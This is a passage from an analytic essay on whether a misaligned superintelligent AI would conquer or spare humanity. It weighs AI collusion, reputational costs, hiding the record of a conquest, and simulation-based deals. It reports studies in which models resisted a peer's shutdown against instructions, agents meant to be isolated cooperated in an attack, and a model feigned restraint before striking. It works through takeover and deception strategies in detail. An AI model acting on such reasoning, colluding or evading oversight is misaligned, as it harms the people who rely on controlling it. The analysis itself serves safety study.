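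It is also unclear how long AIs would remain evenly matched. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two competitors are each one month behind the leading AI company. If strength doubled every four months, that lead would make the leader about 19% stronger than either competitor. If it doubled every week, the leader would be almost 20 times as strong, and its rivals would do little to deter it.

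### Collusion and division of the spoils

The strength of an AI's rivals matters less if they are willing to help it. Copies of the same AI may find cooperation easiest. If they all want more prime numbers found, it makes no difference which copy finds them, so the copies have no gains to divide among themselves. They could still compete if each wanted resources for itself, or if further training had given them different goals.

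AIs with different goals would have to make a deal with each other. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare such AIs to factions of sociopaths in a city that children nominally govern. The children can reward informers from a chest of treasure, but only until the sociopaths can seize the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AIs to be most tempted to take control when humans are about to get a superhuman AI that shares human goals, because the other AIs would then lose their last chance.

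*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* disputes the assumption that all capable AIs would band together, and examines what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish AIs. One such condition is probably the number of AIs that a plot needs. If an AI gets 10 units for reporting a plot, 40 for joining one that succeeds, and nothing for joining one that fails, it should join only if it thinks the plot has at least a 25% chance of succeeding.

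If the plot needs three other AIs, and each independently has a 70% chance of joining, the chance that all three join is 34%, so joining is worthwhile. If it needs ten others, the chance is below 3%, and reporting the plot is much better. But if the ten are copies that always make the same decision, the chance that all ten join is 70%. Humans would therefore be safer with many different AIs than with many copies of one.

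*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues that even AIs with different goals could behave like those copies. Each would see that they could all gain by conspiring, and would know that any sufficiently smart AI was reasoning the same way. Each could then expect the others to conspire if it did, even without communicating. This requires the AIs to be similar enough that one's choice is good evidence of another's, and to know that they are. It is less plausible when the AIs differ in strength, since a weak AI has more reason than a strong one to fear that its partners will cheat it.

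AIs that fear being cheated might reduce that fear by changing who makes the decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs could build a joint successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or fuse their minds. In a comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a reader imagines a jointly built AI using a robotic police force to uphold the treaty between its makers. Nobody knows how hard it would be to build a successor that both sides could trust, and an AI already worried about being cheated would want to inspect the design carefully.

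Suppose the AIs with strengths of 60 and 50 did make a deal. If they conquered humans together and split the cost of 15 and the gain of 5 in proportion to their strength, they would have about 54.5 and 45.5. Together they would have lost 10 units, but the stronger AI would have kept its lead. A deal therefore removes the danger that the conqueror will fall behind its rival, leaving only the direct cost of the war. If human property were worth 30 instead of 5, both AIs would gain.

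States have made deals like this. In 1772, Russia, Prussia and Austria each annexed part of Poland, partly so that none of them would gain too much at the others' expense. This balancing preserved the three conquerors' relative power but did not protect Poland, which had ceased to exist as a state by 1795, after two more partitions.

### Do today's AIs side with AIs or with humans?

Recent experiments give mixed evidence. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 AI agents into two groups and had them allocate points between pairs of recipients. The agents favored members of their own group, even though the division was arbitrary. This favoritism disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human.

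*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether 12 language models would follow seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabeled, 17.4% when they were labeled as AIs, and 11.8% when they were labeled as human. The difference between the unlabeled and human groups was not statistically significant. When the majority came from another family of AI models, the rate was only 6.9%, so the models did not treat all AIs as one side.

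Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of these group effects. An AI planning a war would presumably reason at length about its allies, so biases in quick answers are weak evidence of whom it would choose. Developers can also change these biases through training. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to defer to people may be why the models did not discount human opinions.

The evidence that AIs sometimes protect each other is stronger. All eight models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, acted against their instructions to save another AI from being shut down, although nobody had asked them to protect it. They did so more often when the other AI had been cooperative. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers' possible explanations include patterns learned from human writing, a general reluctance to harm other agents, and something like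 solidarity among AIs. Whatever the cause, humans could not count on such a model to help them shut down an attacker. But the study did not test whether a model would join another AI in a conquest, which is very different from protecting it from shutdown.

AIs have also worked together outside experiments. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated cooperated during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. They sometimes cooperated badly, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, and many had the same problem to solve, so the incident is better evidence about collusion among copies than about deals between rivals with conflicting goals.

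*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) more directly addresses whether rivals keep the peace. Two AI players chose each round whether to attack or do nothing, and 65% of 80 games ended in an attack. Adding a third player raised the share to 81.3%, while letting two players exchange messages cut it to 42.5%. The extra rival made these models more wary of being attacked and more inclined to strike first. But any attack ended the game, so no player could help the victim or exploit a weakened attacker.

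As of April 2026, researchers had hardly studied how AI agents form coalitions, according to *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026). An experiment more relevant to this question would give several AIs unequal strength, let one attack a much weaker human player, and let the others defend the human, join the attacker or wait.

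## Would conquest harm the AI's reputation in later bargaining?

A war against humans could cost an AI something even if no third party intervened, because anyone who learned of it might be less willing to make agreements with the attacker afterward. An agent's *reputation* is what others infer about its future conduct from its past conduct. Damage to it is costly only under four conditions:

- The AI will have partners to bargain with after the war.
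- They learn what it did.
- They infer from this how it would treat them.
- It needs their trust.

The reputational cost disappears if any one of the conditions fails. For example, an AI that killed everyone, had no rivals and never built a successor would have nobody left to distrust it.

### Possible partners

Surviving humans would know about the conquest and would expect similar treatment in the future. But an AI that needs no human workers would need little from them beyond surrender, intact equipment and an end to sabotage. If it conquered one country at a time, people in the next country would look at how it had treated people in the last.

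Other AIs matter more, because they might own chips, energy or territory that the conqueror wanted to buy. They would probably find out about a war against humanity, but they might not see it as a warning that the same could happen to them.

An AI might also have to bargain with its successors, for example by building a more capable system in return for a promise that the new system would keep the old one running. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Chalmers Reply #2* that older generations could pay younger ones by contract to preserve particular loyalties. An AI that had overthrown its own makers would have set a precedent for its successors to overthrow it, though it would presumably try to design them not to want to.

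The last group is the AI's own copies, if they have become partly independent and their goals have drifted apart. They would know all about the conquest and might wonder what the original would do to them.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI expects to propose 20 deals after a war, each worth 2 units to it. If partners accept 90% of its offers, the deals are worth 20 × 0.9 × 2 = 36 units on average. If conquest lowers acceptance to 60%, they are worth 24, so the AI loses 12 units from the damage to its reputation. If conquering humans would otherwise gain it 5 units more than settling with them, it should settle. But if it expects only one later deal, it loses just 0.6 units, and conquest is worthwhile.

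| Later deals | Loss if acceptance falls from 90% to 80% | Loss if it falls to 60% | Loss if it falls to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

The losses arrive over time, so they matter less to an impatient AI. If the AI makes one deal a year and values each at 90% of the one before, the 12 units of losses count for only about 5.3, barely more than the gain of 5 from conquest. At 80%, they count for about 3. The gain of 5 is also small, since an AI that could seize a planet might gain far more than it would ever get from its remaining partners.

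### How one act can affect many deals

Economists usually explain reputation with the example of a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which hurts both. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten, so it shares. The rival in the nineteenth town can foresee that a price war there would not influence the last town, so it expects the chain to share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain never fights and every rival enters.

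David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, both published in 1982, showed that a little uncertainty changes this result. Suppose rivals think there is a small chance that the chain is one that always fights. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight too, because sharing even once would reveal that it is ordinary, and later rivals would all enter.

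Even a very small suspicion that the chain always fights can keep rivals out. In Kreps and Wilson's model, if a rival would lose as much in a price war as it would gain from sharing the market, it stays out when it thinks the chance that the chain always fights is more than (1/2)ⁿ, where n is the number of towns left, including its own. A one-in-a-thousand suspicion is enough to keep rivals out of the first eleven towns.

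A selfish AI could keep agreements to look trustworthy. If partners think it might be the kind of AI that always keeps them, it has reason to imitate that kind while many deals remain, but less reason as they run out. A dominant AI might have little reason to do so, because humanity could be its last bargaining partner.

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine considered a long-lived player that meets a series of partners. Each partner deals with it once but can see everything it did before. Whenever the player keeps its word to a partner who doubted it would, later partners become more confident that it is the honest kind.

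Suppose partners begin with a 1% belief that an AI always keeps its word, and will trust it once they think it at least 80% likely to do so in their own deal. Until they trust it, each promise it keeps multiplies that belief by at least 1/0.8, or 1.25, so 20 kept promises are enough to raise it above 80%. An AI patient enough to accept 20 poor deals can therefore do nearly as well in the long run as one that everyone trusted from the start.

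A broken promise is harder to recover from because it proves that the AI is not the kind that always keeps its word, and no later good conduct can change that. If partners then refuse every offer, the AI also has no chance to show that it would now behave better.

### What would partners infer?

Partners may think that some AIs keep their word selectively. Suppose they start with these beliefs about an AI:

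- There is a 75% chance that it keeps every agreement.
- There is a 15% chance that it keeps agreements only with parties strong enough to punish it.
- There is a 10% chance that it breaks any agreement when this pays.

The AI then breaks a settlement with humans, who are too weak to punish it. This rules out the 75% possibility. The possibility that the AI respects strength accounts for 15 of the remaining 25 points, so its probability rises to 60%. A strong partner's confidence falls from 90% to 60%, the same drop as in the worked example. A weak partner's confidence falls from 75% to zero.

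Conquest would most damage the AI's reputation among weak parties, whose trust a dominant AI needs least. Strong partners would be warier of the AI, but they could still bargain with it as long as they stayed strong.

The damage would also depend on whether the AI had promised peace. An AI that attacked without having made an agreement with humans would look aggressive, but it would not have broken a promise. A later attack would therefore damage the AI's reputation more if it had made a formal settlement, as long as others knew about the settlement and cared whether the AI kept its promises to humans.

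### A name for toughness

Conquest can also improve an AI's bargaining position. In the chain store game from economics, the store profits from a reputation for fighting new competitors. Similarly, an AI that had just defeated humanity would have shown that its threats were serious.

Suppose conquest lowers acceptance from 90% to 60%, as before, but frightened partners offer better terms, so that each accepted deal is worth 3.5 units instead of 2. The 20 deals are then worth 42 units, compared with 36 if the AI had kept the peace. Its reputation has become more valuable even though fewer partners will deal with it. The better terms exactly offset the lower acceptance rate when each accepted deal is worth 3 units.

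Which effect is larger depends on the deals the AI wants to make. Partners need to trust the AI if they must deliver chips now and wait a year for payment. A threat to make them give up territory works only if they fear the AI, but fear may lead them to arm or form alliances instead.

An AI could also try to acquire both reputations. Mongol armies in the thirteenth century often spared cities that submitted at once and massacred the people of cities that resisted. The promise to spare cities made the threat more effective, because a city that expected a massacre either way would have had no reason to surrender. An AI that conquered in stages would have a similar reason to treat people well after they surrendered, but this would give it no reason to avoid attacking them.

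*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found that a reputation for restraint can invite attack. Three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, every model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then practiced it. Its opponents believed it, concluded that they could escalate safely, and beat it every time.

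GPT-5.2 behaved very differently as a deadline approached. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then chose a series of nuclear strikes. Its opponent, Gemini 3 Flash, had just cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but often went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. Years of small, honest deals with an AI might therefore reveal little about what it would do when it could seize everything.

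No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. The instructions probably contributed to this. One scenario, for example, included a warning that allies would desert a leader who backed down. Each game also ended with the crisis, so the winner never had to bargain with anyone who had watched, which makes the study weaker evidence about trust after a conflict than about toughness during one.

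### Hanson's precedent argument

An AI might also leave humans alone to protect its own property. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Robin Hanson (2009) points out that many groups could rob or kill a smaller group if they coordinated. Short people could attack tall people, and workers could take everything retirees own. Such plots are rare within a society, partly because they are hard to organize. A successful plot would also make another one easier, so the winners would have to fear becoming the next victims. Hanson concludes that AIs that became powerful gradually, under the same laws as humans, would have no more reason to exterminate people than people now have to exterminate retirees.

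Suppose ten equally strong AIs own 100 units each, and each could gain 5 by dividing up human property. Doing so sets a precedent, and nine of them later rob the tenth. Each robber gains about 11 units, and the victim loses 100. An AI equally likely to be any of the ten breaks even on the robbery on average, so the precedent alone does not deter it from taking human property.

The risk of later robbery deters the AIs if robbery destroys wealth. If a later robbery destroys 30 of the victim's 100 units, each AI loses 3 units on average, so two such robberies would outweigh the 5 units gained from humans. Risk-averse AIs would want to avoid the precedent even if robbery destroyed nothing.

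Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (2026) argues that even if human labor were worthless, taking people's property would weaken every AI's confidence that it could keep its own, and AIs would then invest less. Assadi compares this to the United States, where 49 states could amend the constitution, defeat Alaska and take its roughly $1 trillion of wealth. He thinks they do not do so mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterward. He cites Russia's economic collapse after the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and seized crops between 1918 and 1921 as an example of what can happen when property is not safe.

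Neither case isolates the effect of precedent. Americans have friends and relatives in Alaska and would object to robbing them for that reason alone. Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from the people who produced most of the country's food and goods. A conqueror that took land from people who produced nothing would not discourage production in the same way.

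The argument also does not apply to a single dominant AI, because no other party could rob it. Assadi accepts this. He thinks one system is unlikely to suddenly outgrow all others, and puts the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software at 5–10%. But an AI could also become dominant more slowly, or by allying with its rivals.

### Can a rule exclude humans?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply on the If Anyone Builds It website that even if AIs needed property rules among themselves, those rules might not cover humans. Similarly, someone who watches a farmer collect eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer steals from people. Human law leaves animals out almost completely, and this has not made human property less secure.

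American history partly supports the reply. Settlers continued to buy, sell and invest in land of their own while they were taking Native American land. The precedent seems to have worried people who resembled the victims. Assadi argues that when the government broke its treaties with the Cherokee and other tribes, the remaining tribes took its offers less seriously, which made later wars worse. This fits the example in which a broken agreement destroys weak partners' trust but only reduces strong partners' trust.

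Any AI that might fall behind would feel threatened if it thought the conqueror's rule was to take from anyone too weak to resist, rather than only from humans. Conquering humanity fits both rules, so weaker AIs could not be sure which one the conqueror was following. They would have less to worry about if all AIs were clearly distinct from humans and roughly equal to each other.

For this reason, Hanson recommends bringing artificial minds into ordinary society as fully as possible, with the same institutions for everyone. If humans and AIs owned companies together and the AIs varied widely in ability, a plot against "the humans" would have no obvious boundary. Assadi expects something like this if AI develops gradually. He notes that Amazon is far better organized than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet the man's property is safe. But both are subject to a government stronger than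 Amazon, and a society of AIs might have no equivalent.

Humans also differ from hens in already owning nearly everything. AIs would acquire much of their property from humans, under human law. If they declared all human ownership invalid, they might have to settle which of their own purchases still counted. This could cause expensive disputes, though the AIs might avoid most of these by agreeing that each AI keeps whatever it holds on a certain date.

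### Do states suffer for breaking their word?

Douglas Gibler (2008) found in *The Costs of Reneging* that leaders who had failed to honor an alliance were less likely to form new ones. An AI that broke a settlement would face a fairly similar cost, except that the betrayed ally in Gibler's study was another state, so potential partners could easily imagine themselves in its place.

Jonathan Mercer doubts that reputations form so simply. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), he examined crises before the First World War and argued that observers attribute a state's unwelcome acts to its character and its welcome ones to circumstances. When an adversary backs down, its opponents tend to think that it had no choice and expect it to stand firm next time. Backing down therefore rarely gives it a reputation for weakness.

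Mercer and Gibler could both be right, because Mercer wrote about reputations for resolve, whereas Gibler studied kept and broken commitments. If Mercer's account held for AIs, AIs that disliked the conquest of humanity would take it as evidence of the conqueror's character. Those that welcomed it, perhaps because it opened up land they wanted, would attribute it to circumstances and remain willing to trade with the conqueror. An AI that spared humans might also get little credit, since wary observers could assume that it had been too weak to attack.

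The bias Mercer described is a human one, and AIs might reason about evidence more consistently. But they might also have learned the same bias from human writing.

### Experiments with AI agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, worked out when selfish agents would help strangers for the sake of their reputation. In each round of their game, one agent can pay a cost c to give another a larger benefit b. The two never meet again, and the helper is due to receive help from someone else in the next round. If others will refuse to help an agent that refused, it loses b one round later by saving c now. Helping is worthwhile when

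γ ≥ c/b,

where γ measures patience in the same way as δ in Thompson's model. If help costs 1 and is worth 3, γ has to be at least one third.

Cooperation also requires that the game have no known end and that agents learn how others have behaved, either directly or through gossip. Without these conditions, the only stable outcome is that nobody helps. That outcome remains stable even when all the conditions hold, because an agent gains nothing by helping if the others will refuse to help it regardless.

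When the researchers let language models post public comments about each other, the models identified persistent cheats and gradually stopped helping them. Models trained to reason at length tended to help only when their reputation made it worthwhile, while ordinary chat models often helped even when it wasn't. A more capable AI might therefore spare humans for the sake of its reputation, but only if the four conditions held.

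AI agents can remember how others behave. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five agents kept their memories through 50 games of Avalon, in which players hide which side they are on. Their descriptions of each other became fairly stable. They called one player "subtle" 38 times and another "straightforward" 29 times.

Language models do not always use information about a partner's past behavior well. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. They scored payoffs on a scale from 0, when everyone plays selfishly, to 1, when everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 in single games. When they met a new partner each round, the average rose to 0.32 if they could see the partner's recent moves, but only to 0.23 if they could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

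The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. But a bad record did hurt, since the models played selfishly 80–100% of the time against partners that had just played selfishly.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested small open models and found that those trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them. An AI that expected to bargain with such partners would have little reason to fear for its reputation. Reasoning models tended to pursue immediate gains, but a short reminder to maximize their total over all rounds made several of them more willing to reciprocate both good and bad treatment.

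In all these experiments, the agents judged each other by how they had treated fellow players. None of the experiments tested whether an AI would distrust another for mistreating humans, so AIs might ignore such mistreatment.

In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Salib argues that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and less well between strangers. A few powerful AIs that traded constantly would be such a community. Each would care what the others thought of it, but so small a group could easily agree that robbing humans did not count against an AI's reputation.

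### Hiding the record

A victor could destroy archives, blame humans for starting the war or claim that they had died out by accident. This would protect its reputation only if later partners had no records of their own. In the worked example, the AI gains 5 units from conquering and loses 12 if its partners learn about it. Attacking therefore has a positive expected value if the chance of discovery is below 5/12, or about 42%.

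Other AIs active during the war would be hard to deceive about it, because they would have their own cameras, messages and memories. The conqueror might more easily deceive its successors and copies, since it could choose what they remembered. But copies that knew the conqueror could edit their memories might doubt its other assurances.

A bargaining partner that knew humans had built the AI would want to know what had happened to them. If an AI that had treated its makers well could easily prove it, a refusal to offer proof would look like an admission that it had treated them badly. But if any conqueror could fake convincing recordings of happy humans, an AI that had spared them would gain nothing by showing its own, and concern for its reputation would no longer be a reason to spare them.

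### Replacing reputation with inspection or contracts

People judge each other by past conduct partly because they cannot see each other's intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. An AI that could prove it would honor a particular deal would not need a clean record. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could take part in such arrangements, because people could not tell an honest design from a deceptive one.

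An inspector could examine the AI's memories, which would make a conquest harder to hide. But the inspection could also show that the AI robs humans but reliably keeps its agreements with other AIs. This would remove the uncertainty that led strong partners to lower their estimate from 90% to 60%.

Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well. Neural networks are opaque, even to themselves, and sharing their internal numbers might not reveal how they will act. If AIs jointly built another AI to enforce their agreements, one party might hide a flaw in it that a less capable party would miss. As long as AIs have to predict each other's behavior partly from the past, a record of conquest could still count against an AI.

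Binding contracts could also replace reputation. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, the average score rose to 0.80 when models could sign enforceable agreements to pay each other for particular actions, and to 0.70 when they could hand their decisions to a mediator whose plan they all knew. Both scores were more than twice the best score from showing models their partners' records.

If contracts or inspection made 12 of the 20 later deals in the worked example completely safe, conquest would affect only the other eight. The AI's loss from a damaged reputation would fall from 12 units to 4.8, slightly less than the 5 units it would gain by conquering. The remaining loss would come only from deals that were too vague to write down, too difficult to check or too large for anyone to enforce.

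## Could parties the AI has never met give it reason for restraint?

A dominant AI with no rivals on Earth could not be sure it had none elsewhere. Alien civilizations might exist beyond the range of its telescopes, or someone might be running its world as a computer simulation. Some writers argue that even a small chance of being judged by them would make sparing humans worthwhile.

Whether an AI would agree depends partly on how it makes decisions. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) summarizes the two main theories. *Causal decision theory* recommends the act with the best prospects, holding fixed everything the agent cannot control. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act with the best prospects given that the agent performs it, so it also treats the act as evidence about things the agent cannot affect.

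The theories give different answers when two copies of an AI sit in separate rooms and each must choose whether to share or grab. A causal reasoner treats the other copy's choice as fixed and grabs. An evidential reasoner expects the other copy to make the same choice it does, so it shares. An agent following *functional decision theory*, a newer proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also shares, because it chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs.

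| Reason to spare humans | Who might respond | Decision theory needed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI may meet aliens later | Alien civilizations or their AIs | Causal is enough |
| The AI may be in a simulated test | Whoever runs the simulation | Causal is enough, if the AI thinks it may be the simulated copy |
| Distant AIs may reason as it does | AIs it will never meet | Evidential or functional |

### How small a chance would be enough?

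Suppose that sparing humans would cost an AI a billionth of its resources, and that being caught after killing them would cost it half. If q is the chance of being caught, sparing them is worthwhile when

q × 1/2 > 1/1,000,000,000,

so any chance above two in a billion is enough. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that even a remote possibility of being tested would justify spending 0.0000001% of the universe, which is also a billionth, on kindness to humans.

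But imagined observers could have the opposite demand. They might reward ruthless AIs and punish soft-hearted ones. If r is the chance of losing half of everything for sparing humans, the AI should spare them only when

(q − r) × 1/2 > 1/1,000,000,000.

If q is ten in a billion and r is nine in a billion, the expected gain from mercy is 0.5 billionths, which is less than the AI gives up by showing mercy. If r is five in a billion, the gain is 2.5 billionths, and mercy is worthwhile again. The AI therefore needs some reason to think merciful observers are more likely than ruthless ones.

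The AI could also imagine observers who want something other than restraint, such as gold obelisks. If it met every demand that took a billionth of its resources and had a slightly better than two-in-a-billion chance of mattering, a billion such demands would use up everything it had. An AI that noticed this might decide to ignore very small probabilities.

### Meeting aliens

An AI that spread through space might eventually meet another civilization. Robin Hanson and his colleagues propose that fast-expanding civilizations are rare, and that humans see none because light from their expansion has not reached Earth yet. If so, an AI from Earth should expect to meet one someday.

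Aliens who learned that the AI had destroyed its makers might treat it as a threat or refuse to trade with it. Their own AI might be loyal to the species that built it and want to punish an AI that was disloyal to its makers. Living humans would be evidence of the AI's restraint, and showing them might be safer than sharing its code, which could reveal its weaknesses to a stranger of unknown strength.

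However, the meeting would be far in the future. Matolcsi (2024) reasons in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light-years away, because otherwise they would already have conquered Earth. Even if both sides traveled at nearly the speed of light, they would not meet for about 50 million years. An AI that discounted the future by as little as 0.0001% a year would give almost no weight to a loss that far in the future. This argument for restraint therefore applies only to extremely patient AIs with goals that extend far beyond Earth.

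Aliens might also struggle to check how humans were doing. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) points out that two civilizations might touch only at their borders, so neither could easily verify what happens deep inside the other's territory. The aliens would also have to rule out faked evidence, as the AI's partners on Earth would. Even if the evidence were genuine, it would show little generosity if keeping humans took only a billionth of the AI's resources. Treating them much better would be a stronger signal but would take more resources.

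### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that a newcomer might face an established order as well as individual aliens. His "cosmic host" is the entity or group whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It could be made up of galactic civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation or a god. He thinks a host probably exists, because an infinite universe, a multiverse or a simulation would each be enough for there to be one.

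Members of the host might share norms, as countries share the Geneva Conventions. Bostrom argues that a newcomer would have prudential and moral reasons to respect these norms. He compares the newcomer to a visitor who follows the house rules even when they seem odd.

The host might have influence even in places it could never reach. For example, it might control a distant galaxy and build paperclips there if it predicts that an AI on Earth will follow its norms. An AI that wants paperclips everywhere might comply. An AI that considers only what its actions cause would ignore the offer, because its actions could not cause the prediction, but it might still behave well if it expected to meet the host later.

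Bostrom is advising humans on what kind of superintelligence to build, and he does not claim that the norms protect an AI's creators. He suggests that the host might prefer humans to fail at alignment too, if failed attempts usually produce systems with the same goal and the host consists mostly of such systems. A host like that would probably have little objection to an AI that overthrew its makers.

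According to *What can we say about the cosmic host*, the idea would also require advanced civilizations to be rational, coordinate on a large scale and hold stable preferences about the whole cosmos. Those preferences would have to give newcomers a reason to comply, and a superintelligence would have to be able to discover them. The same essay describes civilizations that might not want to influence anyone, including some that hide and some that sleep for billions of years until the universe is cooler and they can compute more efficiently.

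Doubting these assumptions is not enough to defeat the argument, because even a tiny chance that they are all true would suffice. If an AI gave each of the five assumptions only a 2% chance, and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be 3.2 in a billion, which is still above the threshold. The argument's greater weakness is that nobody knows what the norms would require.

### A message to future AIs

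An AI might also worry that it is already being watched. If advanced civilizations run many simulations of worlds like this one, the AI may well be in one, and whoever runs that simulation may be testing how it treats humans.

*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2017) gives about 40 arguments for sparing humanity, written for future AIs to read while they are above human level but still improving themselves. One is that the AI may be inside a simulation with an unknown number of levels, so it should always behave as if someone were observing it. In another, Turchin proposes a general deal among humans, aliens, simulators and future AIs to protect the lives and values of those who came before them.

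Turchin calculated that the atoms in human bodies would be worth less than one ten-billionth of an AI's resources. If the AI would lose half its resources if caught killing people for those atoms, a two-in-ten-billion chance of being caught would outweigh the benefit. But an AI might kill people to get their land and energy, which are worth far more to it than their bodies.

A reader objected that Turchin's arguments were weak evidence, because someone who wanted to survive would make them whether or not they were true. Turchin replied that a promise is different. He had promised to ask any future benevolent AI to simulate many rogue AIs, an idea he credits to R. Nelson in 2007. An AI could not work out by itself that people had made such promises, and knowing about them might affect its estimate of whether it was in a simulation.

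### Paying simulated AIs to be merciful

Matolcsi turns that commitment into a detailed plan. Suppose humans eventually build a superintelligence that shares their goals and settle much of the universe. They then run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI, realistic enough to fool an AI that has just become able to take over.

To pass the test, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people alone. It must also change its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes much smarter or tries to find out whether its world is real. An AI that passes receives ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails gets at most a server to run on.

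An AI in this position doesn't know whether it is real or simulated. By sparing humans, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated. If s is the chance that it is simulated, sparing them is the better choice when 10s > 1 − s, or when s is above about 9%. A causal reasoner can accept this, because a simulated AI's behavior does cause the reward.

The plan uses rewards rather than threats because a sophisticated AI might make a policy of ignoring threats, since giving in to them encourages others to threaten it. The penalty in the earlier calculation, half the AI's resources, could therefore fail. Matolcsi also has moral objections to threats, and wants even the AIs that fail to be glad that they existed.

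He would adjust the payment to the treatment:

| What the AI does | Payment |
|---|---|
| Leaves humans alone | 10 planets, less a deduction for each person killed in the takeover |
| Also makes improvements to Earth that people accept | Up to 20 planets |
| Leaves only some people alive, but permanently free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone but runs digital copies of them | 2 planets, if the copies are conscious |

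Matolcsi would ask for more from an AI that wanted only to survive. It would be certain to survive if it handed power to a new AI loyal to humans, would have a 50% chance if it only left humans alone, and would have at most a 25% chance if it did neither. This version could give humans back control as well as their lives. But he concedes that such an AI might prefer to conquer the universe and run simulations of its own youth in which every copy survives.

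### Soares's objections

Matolcsi was answering Nate Soares, who had argued that decision theory would not save humanity. Soares saw no particular reason for simulators to reward kindness to humans, since they could just as well reward an AI for pursuing its own goals effectively. Matolcsi replied that the AI would ask who would simulate Earth at exactly this moment, and that the successful descendants of a similar species would be an obvious answer. If Matolcsi is right, the demands for kindness and for effective pursuit of the AI's own goals do not cancel out.

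The AI might also be able to tell that its world is real. Reality has far more computing power than any simulation inside it, and simulators might find it hard to fake a global stock market's reaction to a superintelligence's trades. Matolcsi's main reply is that the AI has to commit itself before it is smart enough to run such checks. He adds that simulators could tamper with its senses or reasoning, and that the outside world might have different physics. *Karma Tests* even raises the possibility that simulators could remove evidence of the outside world from mathematics and logic themselves, which is much harder to make sense of than faking a stock market.

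Another objection concerns who could offer the AI enough to make restraint worthwhile. An AI might care about the total number of planets it gets across all possible worlds. If humans had a 20% chance of keeping control of AI, an offer of ten planets in return for sparing one would gain the AI two planets on average and lose it 0.8. If their chance was one in a million, the survivors would have to offer about a million planets for each one spared, which is still a tiny part of the 20 billion galaxies within reach.

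Soares thinks the relevant chance could be far smaller. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. People who are 20% confident of success need not succeed in 20% of the branches, just as someone who has not calculated a digit of pi may think there is a 50% chance that it is even, though the digit is the same in every branch. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips, survivors would exist in only about one in 38 sextillion branches, and trading away all their matter would hardly get the people in the other branches a single star.

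Matolcsi answers that the survivors could come from any civilization similar enough to think of the same plan, including versions of humanity whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago. In the comments on his essay, Soares agrees that chance events have much more influence the earlier they happen.

The survivors might also decide not to keep their promise. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that nothing people do today can bind them after superintelligence arrives. He compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his adult wealth on comic books. Matolcsi thought a rich adult might well keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures.

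Another commenter suggested that an AI that had killed everyone could also simulate young AIs, to make its younger self expect to get away with killing humans. If humans were unlikely to win, the AI could run far more simulations than they could. The commenter concluded that running more simulations would not raise the human share above roughly their chance of winning, much as in the bargaining model. Matolcsi replied that most of the resources go to the payments, not the simulations. Some humans would give up many planets to save Earth, but an AI that valued every planet equally would lose by outbidding them.

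### What Soares conceded

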